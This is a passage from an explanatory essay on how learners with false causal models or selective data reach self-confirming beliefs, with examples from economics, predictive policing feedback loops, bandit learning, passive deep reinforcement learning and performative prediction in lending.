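The dieter was healthy on half the days with the supplement (125 of 250) and half the days without it (375 of 750). Their choice of days had nothing to do with their health, so this comparison is as good as a randomised trial. The diagram also implies that, once the marker is known, knowing whether the dieter took the supplement doesn't help predict their health. It predicts that 80 percent of days with a normal marker are healthy, with or without the supplement, but the true figures are 50 percent with it and 100 percent without.

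Spiegler offers two reasons why the dieter might never make these comparisons. First, someone using a causal diagram may attend mainly to the correlations along its arrows, and this one has no arrow from supplement to health. Second, the data may be incomplete. In a 2014 paper, Spiegler develops the second reason with a large dataset in which every row includes the marker but lacks either the action or the state of health. For example, a pharmacy might have records of supplements and markers, while a clinic has records of markers and health. An analyst who fills each gap by drawing from rows with the same marker reading gets a complete table that fits *a* → *c* → *h* exactly, even if the analyst started with no causal opinion.

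Medical researchers do something similar when they study a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for an outcome too slow to observe. Ambuehl and colleagues give the example of using blood pressure to connect salt to longevity. They report a result by Eliaz, Spiegler and Weiss that combining the link between salt and blood pressure with the link between blood pressure and longevity can produce an apparent correlation of up to 0.5, even if salt and longevity are uncorrelated. An analyst who can choose a long chain of intermediate markers can bring the apparent correlation arbitrarily close to 1.

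Checking average accuracy would not expose the dieter's error either. At *q* = 0.25, they expect to be healthy on 80 percent of days with the supplement and 40 percent without. This gives an average of 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5, which is correct. Spiegler proves in *Can Agents with Causal Misperceptions Be Systematically Fooled?* that the agent's average prediction is correct whatever the true distribution, provided the agent's diagram directly links any two variables that it shows as causes of a third. No variable in the dieter's chain has two causes, so the condition holds trivially.

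Adding a direct arrow from supplement to health would correct the dieter's decision, although the arrow from marker to health would still be backwards. The dieter would then estimate health from both the supplement and the marker, and would get 0.5 with or without the supplement. They would conclude that the supplement helps by normalising the marker but does equal harm in some other way, and would stop buying it.

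### Untried actions and models that cannot be right

An agent's beliefs and behaviour are in a steady state when the data the behaviour produces never contradict the beliefs. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines a standard game-theoretic version of this idea, in which each player responds as well as they can to their beliefs about the others. Those beliefs must be correct about everything that happens when the players behave as they do, but they may be wrong about situations that never arise. For example, a shopkeeper who never raises prices because they expect a rival to start a price war may be wrong about the rival, and will not find out while prices stay the same.

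The cure for such a belief is to try the avoided action. That would not cure the dieter, who regularly both takes and skips the supplement. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, provide a definition that covers this case. Their agent considers a set of models *Q*θ(*y* | *x*), each giving the probability of every consequence *y* of every action *x*, and the true distribution *Q* may not be in the set. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium the agent's behaviour σ is optimal given its beliefs, and it believes only in models that come as close as possible to the truth. For a single agent with no private signal, closeness means a low value of

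K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) Σ Q(y | x) log [Q(y | x) / Qθ(y | x)]

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence for each action, weighted by how often the agent takes that action. When the agent changes its behaviour, the weights change, and a different wrong model may become the best fit. The dieter's estimates meet this definition because a chain fits the diary most closely when it matches the observed frequencies along each arrow.

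Esponda and Pouzo show that if the behaviour of agents who learn by Bayes' rule converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. If the true distribution is among those the agents consider, the equilibrium is self-confirming, and the agents can be wrong only about what they do not observe. Otherwise, false beliefs can persist through any number of trials. A lender's model that fits the data its own loans produce is a similar fixed point. Machine-learning researchers call such a model performatively stable.

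In one of their examples, an instructor praises or criticises a student after one performance and then watches the next. The two performances are independent, so the feedback has no effect. The instructor assumes that the second performance equals the first plus an effect of the feedback plus noise, which ignores regression to the mean, the tendency for an ordinary result to follow an extreme one. Because students usually improve after a bad performance and slip after a good one, even honest feedback would make criticism look better than praise, by about 1.6 standard deviations.

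The instructor acts on this by criticising some good performances too, although unfair criticism damages their reputation. If that damage is 2 for each standard deviation by which the performance was above average, then in equilibrium the instructor criticises everyone up to about 0.9 standard deviations above average, or roughly 81 percent of students. Only the best students now receive praise, and their performance tends to drop the most next time, so the apparent advantage of criticism grows to about 1.8. The instructor's false belief gets stronger as they act on it, unlike the dieter's, which weakens. The illusion would disappear if the instructor decided whom to praise by coin toss and ignored the earlier records.

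### Agents that can abandon their causal model

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies an agent that, unlike the dieter and the instructor, can question its model. The framework represents the world as a set of variables. A fixed equation for each variable gives its value from the other variables and from outside circumstances, which may be redrawn at random every period. An action sets some variables and reveals the values of others. The agent spreads its belief over several candidate sets of equations and has a fallback belief in case it observes something they all rule out. It values an action for the immediate payoff and for what it may learn.

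A belief and an action form a steady state when the action is optimal given the belief and no observation that could result from the action would change the belief. Halpern and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary tribe who perform a ritual before every sunrise, convinced that the sun would otherwise stay down. They value a morning with the ritual at 9 and a morning without it at 0. Because they also expect to learn nothing by skipping the ritual, they never skip it, and the sun rises each day as they expect. A single missed morning would show them they were wrong. In contrast, a colonial governor who pays a bounty for dead cobras discovers his mistake by acting on it. Locals start breeding snakes, the cobra population rises, and the governor has to revise his model.

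If chance plays no part, and the candidates and fallbacks together include the true equations, the agent always reaches a steady state. This is because each change of belief eliminates at least one candidate, and there are finitely many. The agent may still end up with a false candidate, as the tribe does.

When outcomes are random, the agent may never settle on one action. Suppose two levers each pay 50% of the time, but the agent is sure that one pays 75% of the time and the other 50%. It starts by favouring the right-hand lever. Each win there multiplies the odds that this is the better lever by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each loss multiplies them by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so one win and one loss together reduce the odds by a quarter. Eventually the agent switches to the left-hand lever, where the same thing happens. Halpern and colleagues show that it switches back and forth forever. No single result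 is impossible under either of its hypotheses, so it never uses its fallback belief.

They also describe an agent that suspects its list of candidates is incomplete, so it assigns each action a probability of producing a surprise and assigns a value to being surprised. This could persuade the tribe to skip a morning, but only if they thought a surprise was likely or valuable enough to justify risking the sun. An agent satisfied with what it expects to get has little reason to explore this way.

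### A central bank that studies its own inflation

The best-known application concerns American inflation, which climbed through the 1960s and 1970s and fell sharply in the early 1980s under Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker. *The conquest of American inflation* (Sargent and Söderström, 2000) summarises a book in which Thomas Sargent explains this rise and fall through what policymakers could learn from data their own policies had produced. In 1960 Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow had found that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a pattern known as the Phillips curve, and suggested accepting more inflation to reduce unemployment. In Sargent's model, only unexpected inflation reduces unemployment, which returns to its natural rate once the public expects higher prices.

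Spiegler's 2014 paper gives a short version of the argument. In it, the natural rate of unemployment is 5 percent, and each point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by one point. The central bank picks an inflation target, which the public sees and expects, and actual inflation misses the target by a small random amount. The bank wants to minimise the sum of squared inflation and squared unemployment. Since unemployment will average 5 percent at any target, the best target is zero.

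The bank's diagram leaves out expectations and runs from policy to inflation to unemployment. In its data, all the variation in inflation comes from the random misses. Nobody expected those, so each extra point of inflation does go with a point less unemployment. The bank assumes that a change of target would have the same effect. At a target of 5 percent, it thinks that cutting inflation by a point would raise unemployment by a point and that the harm would cancel the benefit, so it keeps the target. New data keep confirming the slope, and the country has 5 percent inflation without lower unemployment in return.

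The bank's inflation choice also depends on the direction of its regression. Sargent and Söderström consider a bank that regresses inflation on unemployment instead of the reverse. This makes the trade-off look more favourable, so the bank chooses higher inflation. QuantEcon's *Self-Confirming Equilibria*, a lecture on the same model, stresses that the two equilibria differ only in the direction of the regression. In the example above, if the random shocks to inflation and unemployment are equally large, each point of inflation appears to lower unemployment by two points, and the bank settles at 10 percent inflation.

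Sargent calls these outcomes self-confirming equilibria, although the bank's model is wrong. Esponda and Pouzo note that macroeconomists use the term in this broader sense. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, trace both self-confirming equilibrium and Robert Lucas's criticism of policy models to false beliefs about play that has not occurred. Lucas had argued that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so estimates made under one policy can't be relied on under another. The bank is also mistaken about something it has not tried. The random misses in inflation partly serve as experiments, but they only show how people respond to surprises, and the bank needs to know what happens under a lasting change that people can see coming.

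In Sargent's full model, if the central bank gives all past data equal weight, its estimates converge and inflation stays high. If it suspects that the economy is changing and gives recent data more weight, its estimates keep moving, and a run of chance events can convince it that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment has disappeared. It then cuts inflation. The bank does better this way than with equal weighting, even though the economy is not actually changing. In a simulation of 1,000 periods, inflation starts near 5 percent, drops almost to zero, stays there for a long time, creeps back up and drops again.

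The simulated drops resemble Volcker's disinflation, so the mechanism could have produced it, but it is harder to say whether it did. Sargent and Söderström acknowledge that most macroeconomists prefer another account, in which policymakers learned the correct theory and acted on it. Average inflation does not settle the question either, because in the basic model a government that understands expectations perfectly but cannot commit to low inflation in advance ends up with the same 5 percent.

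### When an agent must have learned the true causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that any agent able to do well under a sufficiently wide range of shifts must have learned a causal model of whatever produces its data. This seems to rule out agents whose behaviour keeps a false causal model looking true. An outsider who knew the agent's best decision under every shift could reconstruct the causal diagram and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the agent's payoff. If the agent falls slightly short of the best decisions, the outsider recovers an approximate model, which may lack some weak arrows. The errors grow in proportion to the shortfall while it is small.

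The shifts include every "local intervention" and every random mixture of local interventions. A local intervention changes one variable by a rule that ignores all the others, for example by fixing its value, adding a constant or flipping yes to no. It can change any variable in the environment, including those the agent cannot see. The agent knows which shift has occurred but gets no chance to retrain.

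An agent's bets can reveal its causal model. Suppose an agent bets at even odds on whether the dieter will be healthy, knowing that one of two interventions will occur. With probability *p* an infection makes the dieter ill, and otherwise a drug holds the marker at normal. An agent that shares the dieter's diagram, with the estimates from *q* = 0.25, puts the chance of health at 0.8(1 − *p*) and bets on health until *p* reaches 0.375. An agent with the true diagram puts it at 0.5(1 − *p*) and bets on illness as soon as *p* is above zero. An observer who sees only the first agent's bets can calculate the 0.8 from the value of *p* at which the agent switches. The proof applies the same method to an agent that always makes the best possible decision, so the observer recovers the true numbers.

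The theorem covers only tasks that meet two further conditions. First, the best decision must depend on the environment, so that at least some shifts would change it. Second, the decision must not alter anything in the environment that affects the payoff. Forecasting and classification usually qualify if nobody acts on the output. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to agents that change their surroundings, because the second condition mainly simplifies the proof, but they do not prove this.

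The dieter's task violates the first of these premises. The supplement never affects health, so skipping it is best under every shift, and nothing could be learned from a list of best decisions. The central bank's task violates the second, because the bank's target changes public expectations, which affect unemployment.

More generally, a false model can survive because a steady state only requires the agent's beliefs to fit data from one environment, under the agent's own behaviour. The beliefs need not lead to good decisions even there. The dieter wastes 0.1 a day, and the tribe get up before dawn for nothing. Ambuehl and colleagues take the theorem to mean that causal models are "often necessary for approximately optimal decision-making", which is right for a doctor who moves between wards with different patients and treatments, an example Richens and Everitt use. But the dieter who added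 an arrow from supplement to health makes optimal decisions in an unchanged world, even though their diagram is still wrong. The error would show only if someone offered them a drug that normalised the marker directly. Their diary has no unhealthy day with a normal marker and no supplement, so they would expect the drug to guarantee health and would pay up to 0.5 a day for it, although it would not improve their health.

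The theorem also does not imply that training will produce a causal model whenever one would be useful. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a model that its training data do not identify. The tribe's record of rituals and sunrises does not identify the causal model, and neither did the records in the two-box problem.

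## Patrols, bandits and game players: learners that see only what they choose to look at

A learner that observes selectively can end up with false beliefs even if its causal model is right. For example, a police department that plans patrols based on the crimes its officers found on earlier ones may never learn about the crimes it is missing elsewhere.

### An urn model of patrols

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) reduce the problem to one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds red balls for crimes on record in A and black balls for crimes on record in B. Each morning the department draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, the department adds another ball of that colour. Otherwise the urn stays the same, and crimes in the other district always go unrecorded.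 The department wants to divide patrols in proportion to crime, and the model makes this easier by assuming that the officer finds crime at the true rate in whichever district they visit.

Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to either district, so that an even split would be right. The urn is then a slow version of a Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory in which drawing a colour makes that colour more common. The proportion of colours in such an urn always settles down, but early luck affects where. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, A's long-run share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Starting with more balls reduces the role of luck but ties the outcome to the old records. With 60 red balls and 40 black ones, A's share will probably end up between 50 and 70 percent, and no amount of further patrolling will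 show that the districts are alike. If the department instead chose the district by tossing a coin every morning, its records would eventually show that the two have the same crime rate.

Now suppose the rate in B is 11 percent. B should get 11/21 of the patrols, or about 52 percent. If *x* is B's current share of the balls, its share of new balls is on average

0.11x / (0.11x + 0.10(1 − x))

which is greater than *x* for any *x* between 0 and 1. B's share therefore tends to rise, and Ensign and colleagues prove that in the limit B gets every patrol.

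With rates this close, that limit is very far away. Leaving chance aside, the number of red balls has to grow by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, for the urn to go from an even split to nine black balls for every red one. Even a 60–40 split requires it to grow nearly sixtyfold. For a department with these two districts, early luck and old records would be a bigger worry than the runaway itself. The runaway matters sooner when the rates differ more. If B's rate were 20 percent, the red balls would only have to grow ninefold for B to get nine patrols in ten.

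Ensign and colleagues also simulated two Oakland districts with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. Each ball in the urn had a 1 percent chance of disappearing every day, to imitate software that relies on recent data. The busier district should have received 56.7 percent of patrols, but over 1,000 days its share moved towards 100 percent.

Calls from residents make a large difference because they come from both districts, wherever the officer is. If calls reflect the true crime rates and get the same weight as the officer's finds, the formula in the paper gives B 53.6 percent of patrols in the example with rates of 10 and 11 percent, about one percentage point too many. In the Oakland example, the busier district gets about 60 percent. Under these assumptions, calls remove most of the distortion, though not all of it, as Ensign and colleagues stress.

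### Discounting crimes where patrols were likely

To correct the urn, the department draws a second ball whenever the officer finds a crime, and records the crime only if the two balls differ in colour. If 90 percent of the balls are red, it discards about 90 percent of the crimes found in A and 10 percent of those found in B. Suppose the true rate is 10 percent in both districts. In 1,000 days, the officer makes 900 visits to A and finds 90 crimes, and makes 100 visits to B and finds 10. The department then records nine crimes from each district.

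If *x* is A's current share of the balls, the chance of adding a red ball on a given day is *x* λ_A (1 − *x*) and the chance of adding a black ball is (1 − *x*) λ_B *x*, where λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates in A and B. Both expressions contain the factor *x*(1 − *x*), so new red and black balls arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates, whatever the urn contains.

The original urn went wrong because it counted crimes without counting visits. A department that divided the number of crimes by the number of visits would have found a rate of 10 percent in both districts from the same 1,000 days.

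Ensign and colleagues tried the correction on the algorithm published by PredPol, an American company that sold software for predicting where crime will occur. The algorithm comes from earthquake research and treats each recorded crime as a shock that temporarily raises the risk of aftershocks nearby. As *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) points out, this works well for earthquakes because seismographs record them wherever they happen. In simulations of a year of patrols, the uncorrected algorithm divided patrols between the two Oakland districts very differently from run to run. When the researchers discarded finds before they reached the algorithm, its predictions stayed noisy but fluctuated around the correct ratio. Because the correction leaves the algorithm unchanged, a police department could apply it to software it cannot inspect.

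### Simulated patrols in Oakland and Baltimore

The Oakland figures came from an earlier study, *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which examined how far police records of drug crime differ from actual drug use. Lum and Isaac combined a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched Oakland's demographics, and estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly over the city. Drug arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many as the areas outside them.

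Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated rates of drug use were roughly equal. This disparity came from the old records, since the simulated patrols had not yet added any data. To study feedback, they ran the year again and raised the number of crimes observed in each targeted location by 20 percent. With these additional crimes in its data, the algorithm predicted an ever larger gap between targeted and untargeted locations.

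Surveys record where drug users live, but people may buy or use drugs elsewhere. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum's organisation, replies in its *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. The group adds that the feedback result would hold even if the survey estimates were wrong, because the algorithm would also make representative data unrepresentative. This is right about the direction of the effect, but the size depends on the 20 percent boost that the researchers assumed.

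A bigger limitation is that the simulation used drug crime. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigated PredPol, notes that Lum and Isaac ran the published algorithm on data they chose themselves and did not study predictions made for a police department. PredPol has said that it uses neither drug offences nor arrests. The simulation is therefore better evidence of what happens when a department uses such software for drug crime than of what PredPol's customers were doing.

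*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's algorithm with the older practice of mapping where past crimes were densest. The study simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore under eight settings, varying the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported any crimes. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50 percent chance of detecting a given crime there, so two officers would detect 75 percent of crimes and three would detect 87.5 percent. PredPol had the highest average accuracy in seven of the eight settings and was usually the fairest by race. But bias grew faster under PredPol than under the older method, so a longer run might have reversed the fairness ranking.

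In some settings the patrols drifted towards White neighbourhoods. This fits the urn model, in which the loop amplifies whatever difference the records start with. But Semsar and colleagues had to treat recorded crime as actual crime, and Lum and Isaac's main point was that records can be badly wrong. A patrol plan that looks biased towards White neighbourhoods by this standard might look different if unrecorded crimes were included.

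### The Los Angeles field trial

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) studied what happened when real officers followed the predictions. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received a daily map with twenty boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. The algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days, and a police analyst picked them on the others. The officers did not know which kind of map they had.

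The ethnic mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day, either across whole divisions or inside the boxes. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, and in the Southwest division they rose from 102 to 208. Reported crime in the boxes was also higher, because the algorithm was better at picking places where crime occurred. Arrests per reported crime on algorithm days were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third, Foothill.

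This eases the worry that minority residents would make up a larger share of arrests when officers used an algorithm's map instead of an analyst's, but it does not show that either kind of map was fair. Analysts may have inherited the same biases from the same records, and Brantingham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with. The counts inside the boxes were also small. In Southwest, Black people made up 70 percent of those arrested in analysts' boxes and 76 percent in the algorithm's, a difference that could easily be chance but could also be real.

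The trial also provides little evidence about feedback. Days with the algorithm's maps alternated with days with analysts' maps in the same divisions, so if patrols had gradually distorted the crime records, the distortion could have affected both kinds of map and not shown up in the comparison. A test for feedback would have to use the algorithm in some divisions and analysts' maps in others for a year or more, and base each division's predictions only on its own records.

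### Crimes that victims report

The type of crime is the strongest reason to expect little feedback in Los Angeles. The algorithm targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims usually report themselves, whether or not a patrol was nearby. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses make about 80 percent of crime reports, and police at the scene make about 6 percent. Drug possession seldom has a victim to report it, so records of it depend on officers finding it. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) warns that feedback is worse for offences that police discover, for instance through stop and search.

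Victims' reports can also mislead because reporting rates differ between districts. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) simulated crime in Bogotá using a survey of how many residents had been victims of crime and how many of those victims had told the police. In the district of Usaquén, where only 13 percent of victims reported, a model similar to PredPol's predicted about a fifth of the true number of hot spots. In Kennedy, where 28 percent reported, it predicted 26 percent too many.

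The patrols in this simulation never affect the data, so the error is not auto-induced and the urn correction would not fix it. Akpinar and colleagues divided each district's predictions by its reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots per district closer to the truth but often put them on the wrong streets, because a district's average reporting rate does not show where the unreported crimes took place. A department that switches from crimes officers find to crimes victims report, in order to escape the feedback loop, will therefore still neglect people who don't call the police.

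### The hot stove effect

The urn led the department to overestimate crime in the places it visited most. A learner that correctly divides by the number of visits can underestimate the options it avoids, which looks like the opposite error. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat who has sat on a hot stove lid will not sit on a cold one either.

The simplest example is a bandit arm that gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal chance, so its average reward is 0. A learner tries the arm once, tries it again only if the first reward was +1, and estimates the arm's value by averaging the rewards it received.

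| First try | Second try | Probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | none | 1/2 | −1 |
| +1 | +1 | 1/4 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 1/4 | 0 |

The average estimate is ½ × (−1) + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = −0.25. A learner that was lucky at first tries again and may correct its mistake, but one that was unlucky stops and keeps its mistaken estimate. The payoffs are unbiased. A thousand such learners make about 1,500 tries in total, and the average payoff over all those tries is 0. The bias appears when each learner forms its own estimate, because a single loss then counts as much as two tries by another learner.

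A learner can underestimate an arm even if it never drops it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the average estimate is too low whenever a better first impression leads to a larger second sample, whatever the distribution of payoffs. In his example, payoffs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. Because further payoffs have an expected value of 0, a first average of +1 shrinks on average to 2/12, or about 0.17, after ten more samples, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3 after one more. Over all first impressions, the final estimate averages −0.14, and about 59 percent of learners end up with an estimate below zero.

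The bias grows with the noise in the payoffs and shrinks as the samples get larger. It reverses if the learner collects more data on options that first gave poor results. A firm that investigates every supplier with a poor first delivery, but leaves the others alone, will tend to overrate its suppliers.

These learners take plain averages, and it would be natural to blame them for ignoring how small some samples are. Denrell shows that a Bayesian learner, who does take sample size into account, avoids the bias in one sense but not in another. Suppose an arm is equally likely to be good, paying out three times in four, or bad, paying out one time in four. The learner again tries a second time only after a win. After an initial loss, it gives a probability of 0.25 that the arm is good. After two wins the probability is 0.9, and after a win and a loss it is 0.5. Half of all learners lose first,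 5/16 win twice, and 3/16 win and then lose, so the average belief is

1/2 × 0.25 + 5/16 × 0.9 + 3/16 × 0.5 = 0.5

which is exactly right. Yet half the learners think the arm is probably bad, and fewer than a third think it is probably good. The pessimists are more numerous but less certain, because they stopped after one try. In Denrell's simulations with normal distributions, between 53 and 58 percent of Bayesian learners ended up below the average they had started from, depending on the noise.

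Each learner's estimate is reasonable given the data it has seen. But surveying these estimates without considering how certain each one is would make the arm look worse than it is. Denrell suggests that some apparent prejudices could arise in this way. A firm that hires fewer graduates from a university after a bad experience may keep underrating them without any motive to do so.

Fetchenhauer and Dunning tested one such case with human participants, in an experiment summarised by the Association for Psychological Science. Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in a game played for money. Some learned how every stranger would have behaved, while others learned only about the strangers they had trusted. Participants generally underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were. Those who got feedback on everyone became less cynical than those who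 got it only after trusting, as the theory predicts. However, the participants seem to have been cynical before the experiment began, so it is better evidence that selective feedback preserves cynicism than that it creates it.

The effect doesn't always appear. In *The road not taken* (2026), participants chose repeatedly between two identical options after early results had made one look better. The false impression lasted when they were trying to avoid something unpleasant, but not when they were trying to win money.

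### Weighting by propensity

An analyst can undo selective observation without throwing data away, as the urn correction does. The method is to divide each outcome by the propensity of the action that produced it. Over *n* rounds, the estimated value of an option is

(1/n) Σ yᵢ / pᵢ

where the sum covers the rounds in which the learner chose that option, *y*ᵢ is the outcome and *p*ᵢ the probability of that choice. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, and Ensign and colleagues present their discount as a variant of it. For the 1,000 days of patrols, it gives (90/0.9)/1,000 = 0.1 for A and (10/0.1)/1,000 = 0.1 for B. The same weighting can correct film ratings, which people mostly give to films they chose to watch.

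For weighting to work, every option must have some chance of being chosen. The learner in the smallest example never tries again after a loss, so there is no second result to weight. Suppose instead that it tries again after a loss one time in ten, and each such result counts ten times. An untaken second try counts as 0. If the final estimate is half the first result plus half the weighted second result, the average estimate is exactly 0.

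Propensity weighting does little for an individual learner. After a loss, 90 percent of learners still stop and report −0.5. The rest report either 4.5 or −5.5, even though the arm's reward is always between −1 and 1. The weighting corrects the average over many records but adds much more noise, especially when the propensities are small, so it suits an analyst with a large log better than a learner deciding what to do next.

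The learner must also record its propensities, which takes planning. Ensign and colleagues could calculate them because their simulated department chose districts by a weighted lottery. PredPol's customers sent officers to the boxes with the highest predictions, so a box's chance of selection was 1 or 0, and nobody could learn about the other boxes from what officers found in the chosen ones. Officers on ordinary patrol did go elsewhere, but nobody knows with what probability. A department that wanted usable records could assign a few boxes by lottery every day and record the odds.

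Even a correct log is not enough if the choice depended on something the log leaves out. Suppose officers tend to visit a quiet district when an informant has told them about a drug deal. They will find crime on most of those visits, and weighting by how rarely they go there will make the district look far more dangerous than it is. The tip is a confounder because it influences both the visit and the find. Weighting also doesn't remove any effect the patrol has on crime. If officers deter burglars, the weighted records show the level of burglary when officers are present, which may be lower than when they are away.

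### Learning from another player's games

Choosing its own data also benefits a learner, as can be seen when one learner has to use data that another chose. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took the idea for this comparison from a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, who harnessed two young animals together so that both saw the same things but only one could decide where they went. Only the animal that chose the route developed normal vision.

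Ostrovski and colleagues replaced the animals with two neural networks learning to play Atari video games. For each screen, this kind of network estimates the future score that would follow from each joystick move. It usually plays the move with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. In the tandem experiments, an active network played and learned from its own games. A passive network with the same design but different random starting values trained on the same batches of data in the same order. The researchers let the passive network play only to test it.

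The passive network generally did much worse, although the same data had been sufficient for the active network. Averaged over 57 games, the two networks preferred different moves on more than three quarters of screens. They tended to agree about the value of moves that the active network usually made and to disagree about the others.

The researchers tested three possible causes. One was bootstrapping, in which a network updates each estimate partly from its own estimate of what comes next, so errors can compound. To remove the passive network's reliance on its own estimates, they trained it towards targets calculated by the active network. It stopped overestimating its scores relative to the active network, but still failed to learn most games properly. Bootstrapping therefore amplifies the errors but is not their main source.

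Another factor was the coverage of the data. When the active network made more random moves, the passive network came closer to matching it, presumably because the data then showed what happens after moves the active network would normally avoid. The game itself also sometimes ignored a move and repeated the previous one, but this randomness did not help. Giving the passive network a larger store of past games helped a little but mostly delayed its decline.

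The last was the way neural networks generalise. In a table with a separate entry for every move on every screen, the entries for moves missing from the data would stay unchanged. A network extrapolates to those moves, and nothing in the data corrects its errors there. To test this, Ostrovski and colleagues let the passive network share the active network's lower layers and train only the final one. It then played as well as the active network. Training the ordinary passive network for longer on the same data made it worse, so too little training did not explain its poor play.

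In one version of the experiment, the researchers trained a network, copied it, and froze the original. The original kept playing, and the copy continued training on its games. The copy started with the same skill and policy as the original, but its play soon collapsed in all but the easiest games. This also happened when the copy learned to predict final scores directly, without bootstrapping, so gaps in the data and bad extrapolation seem to be enough to cause the collapse.

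A network that plays its own games can correct its overestimates because it acts on them. If it overestimates the value of jumping off a ledge, it jumps, loses a life and lowers its estimate. A passive network with the same overestimate keeps it, because the twin that generates its data never jumps. This correction is the useful half of the hot stove effect, in which choosing one's own data corrects overestimates but leaves underestimates alone. It is useful because a player that picks the action with the highest estimate makes bad moves when that estimate is too high.

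Much of the gap closed when only 10 to 20 percent of the passive network's training data came from its own games, and the gap disappeared at 50 percent. Part of the improvement may come from variety, since a second player visits different situations. But adding variety with a larger store of the active network's games had only slowed the decline, which suggests that the passive network also benefited from training on its own mistakes. Training it on a third network's games would separate the two effects.

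Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed dataset unless the designers add strong constraints. They tested mainly one family of algorithms, with a store of the most recent million steps, and they note that others had trained good players from complete records of 200 million steps. The result is a reason to be careful with fixed data, but it does not show that learning from it is impossible.

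Self-generated data exposes a learner's errors only if the learner records outcomes that are worse than it expected. The game player lowers its estimate after every bad move. The police department in the urn model adds a ball when an officer finds a crime but does nothing when an officer finds none, so it can send patrols to the wrong district for years without ever recording evidence against that choice.

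## A lender that retrains on the loans its model priced

A bank that lends to every applicant learns how every loan turns out, so its records don't have the gaps that the police department's records have. The records can still mislead the bank, because its model sets the interest rates, and those rates affect whether people default.

Suppose all the applicants look alike on paper, so the model gives each of them the same predicted probability of default, *f*. At the bank's basic interest rate, 6 percent of them default. Higher predictions bring higher rates and more defaults, so a prediction of *f* leads to a default rate of

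0.06 + 0.4*f*

The bank fits its model by minimising the average squared error, (*y* − *f*)², where *y* is 1 for a default and 0 for a loan repaid, so the best prediction for a batch of loans is the share that defaulted. The first model, fitted to loans at the basic rate, predicts 0.06. Each later model predicts the default rate that the previous one produced.

| Prediction in use | Default rate that follows | Average squared error |
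|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.084 | 0.0775 |
| 0.084 | 0.0936 | 0.0849 |
| 0.0936 | 0.0974 | 0.0880 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0900 |

The predictions approach 10 percent and stay there, because a prediction of 10 percent leads to a default rate of 10 percent. From then on the forecasts match the records, and the bank may conclude that it lends to people with a 10 percent risk of default. If a competitor lent to the same people at the basic rate, 6 percent of them would default. The bank's prices cause the other four percentage points.

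### From a model to the data it produces

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, used a lender like this one to introduce a general theory of models that change what they predict. The theory centers on the distribution map, a function D that takes a model θ and gives the distribution of data that results from deploying it. For the bank, D(*f*) is a population in which a share 0.06 + 0.4*f* of borrowers default. In causal diagram notation, D(θ) is the distribution under do(θ).

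The map depends only on the current model, so a given model must produce the same data whenever the bank deploys it. If a year of high rates damaged borrowers' credit for a decade, going back to the old model would not restore the old default rate, and the basic theory would not apply. Other researchers have since extended the theory to data that depend on the whole history of models.

D can also change who the applicants appear to be. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) separate two effects of a lending model. One is the effect of the interest rate on default, and they suggest that a bank might handle it by predicting default for a given borrower at a given rate. The quantity being predicted does not change when the bank changes its prices, but a bank whose score determines the rate cannot estimate it from loans made under a single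 model.

The other effect, which they consider harder to fix, is that applicants change their finances to suit the model. A person might close a credit card because the model counts open cards against them. If closing the card doesn't change their ability to repay, the number of open cards no longer predicts repayment the way it did in the old records.

### Stable models and optimal models

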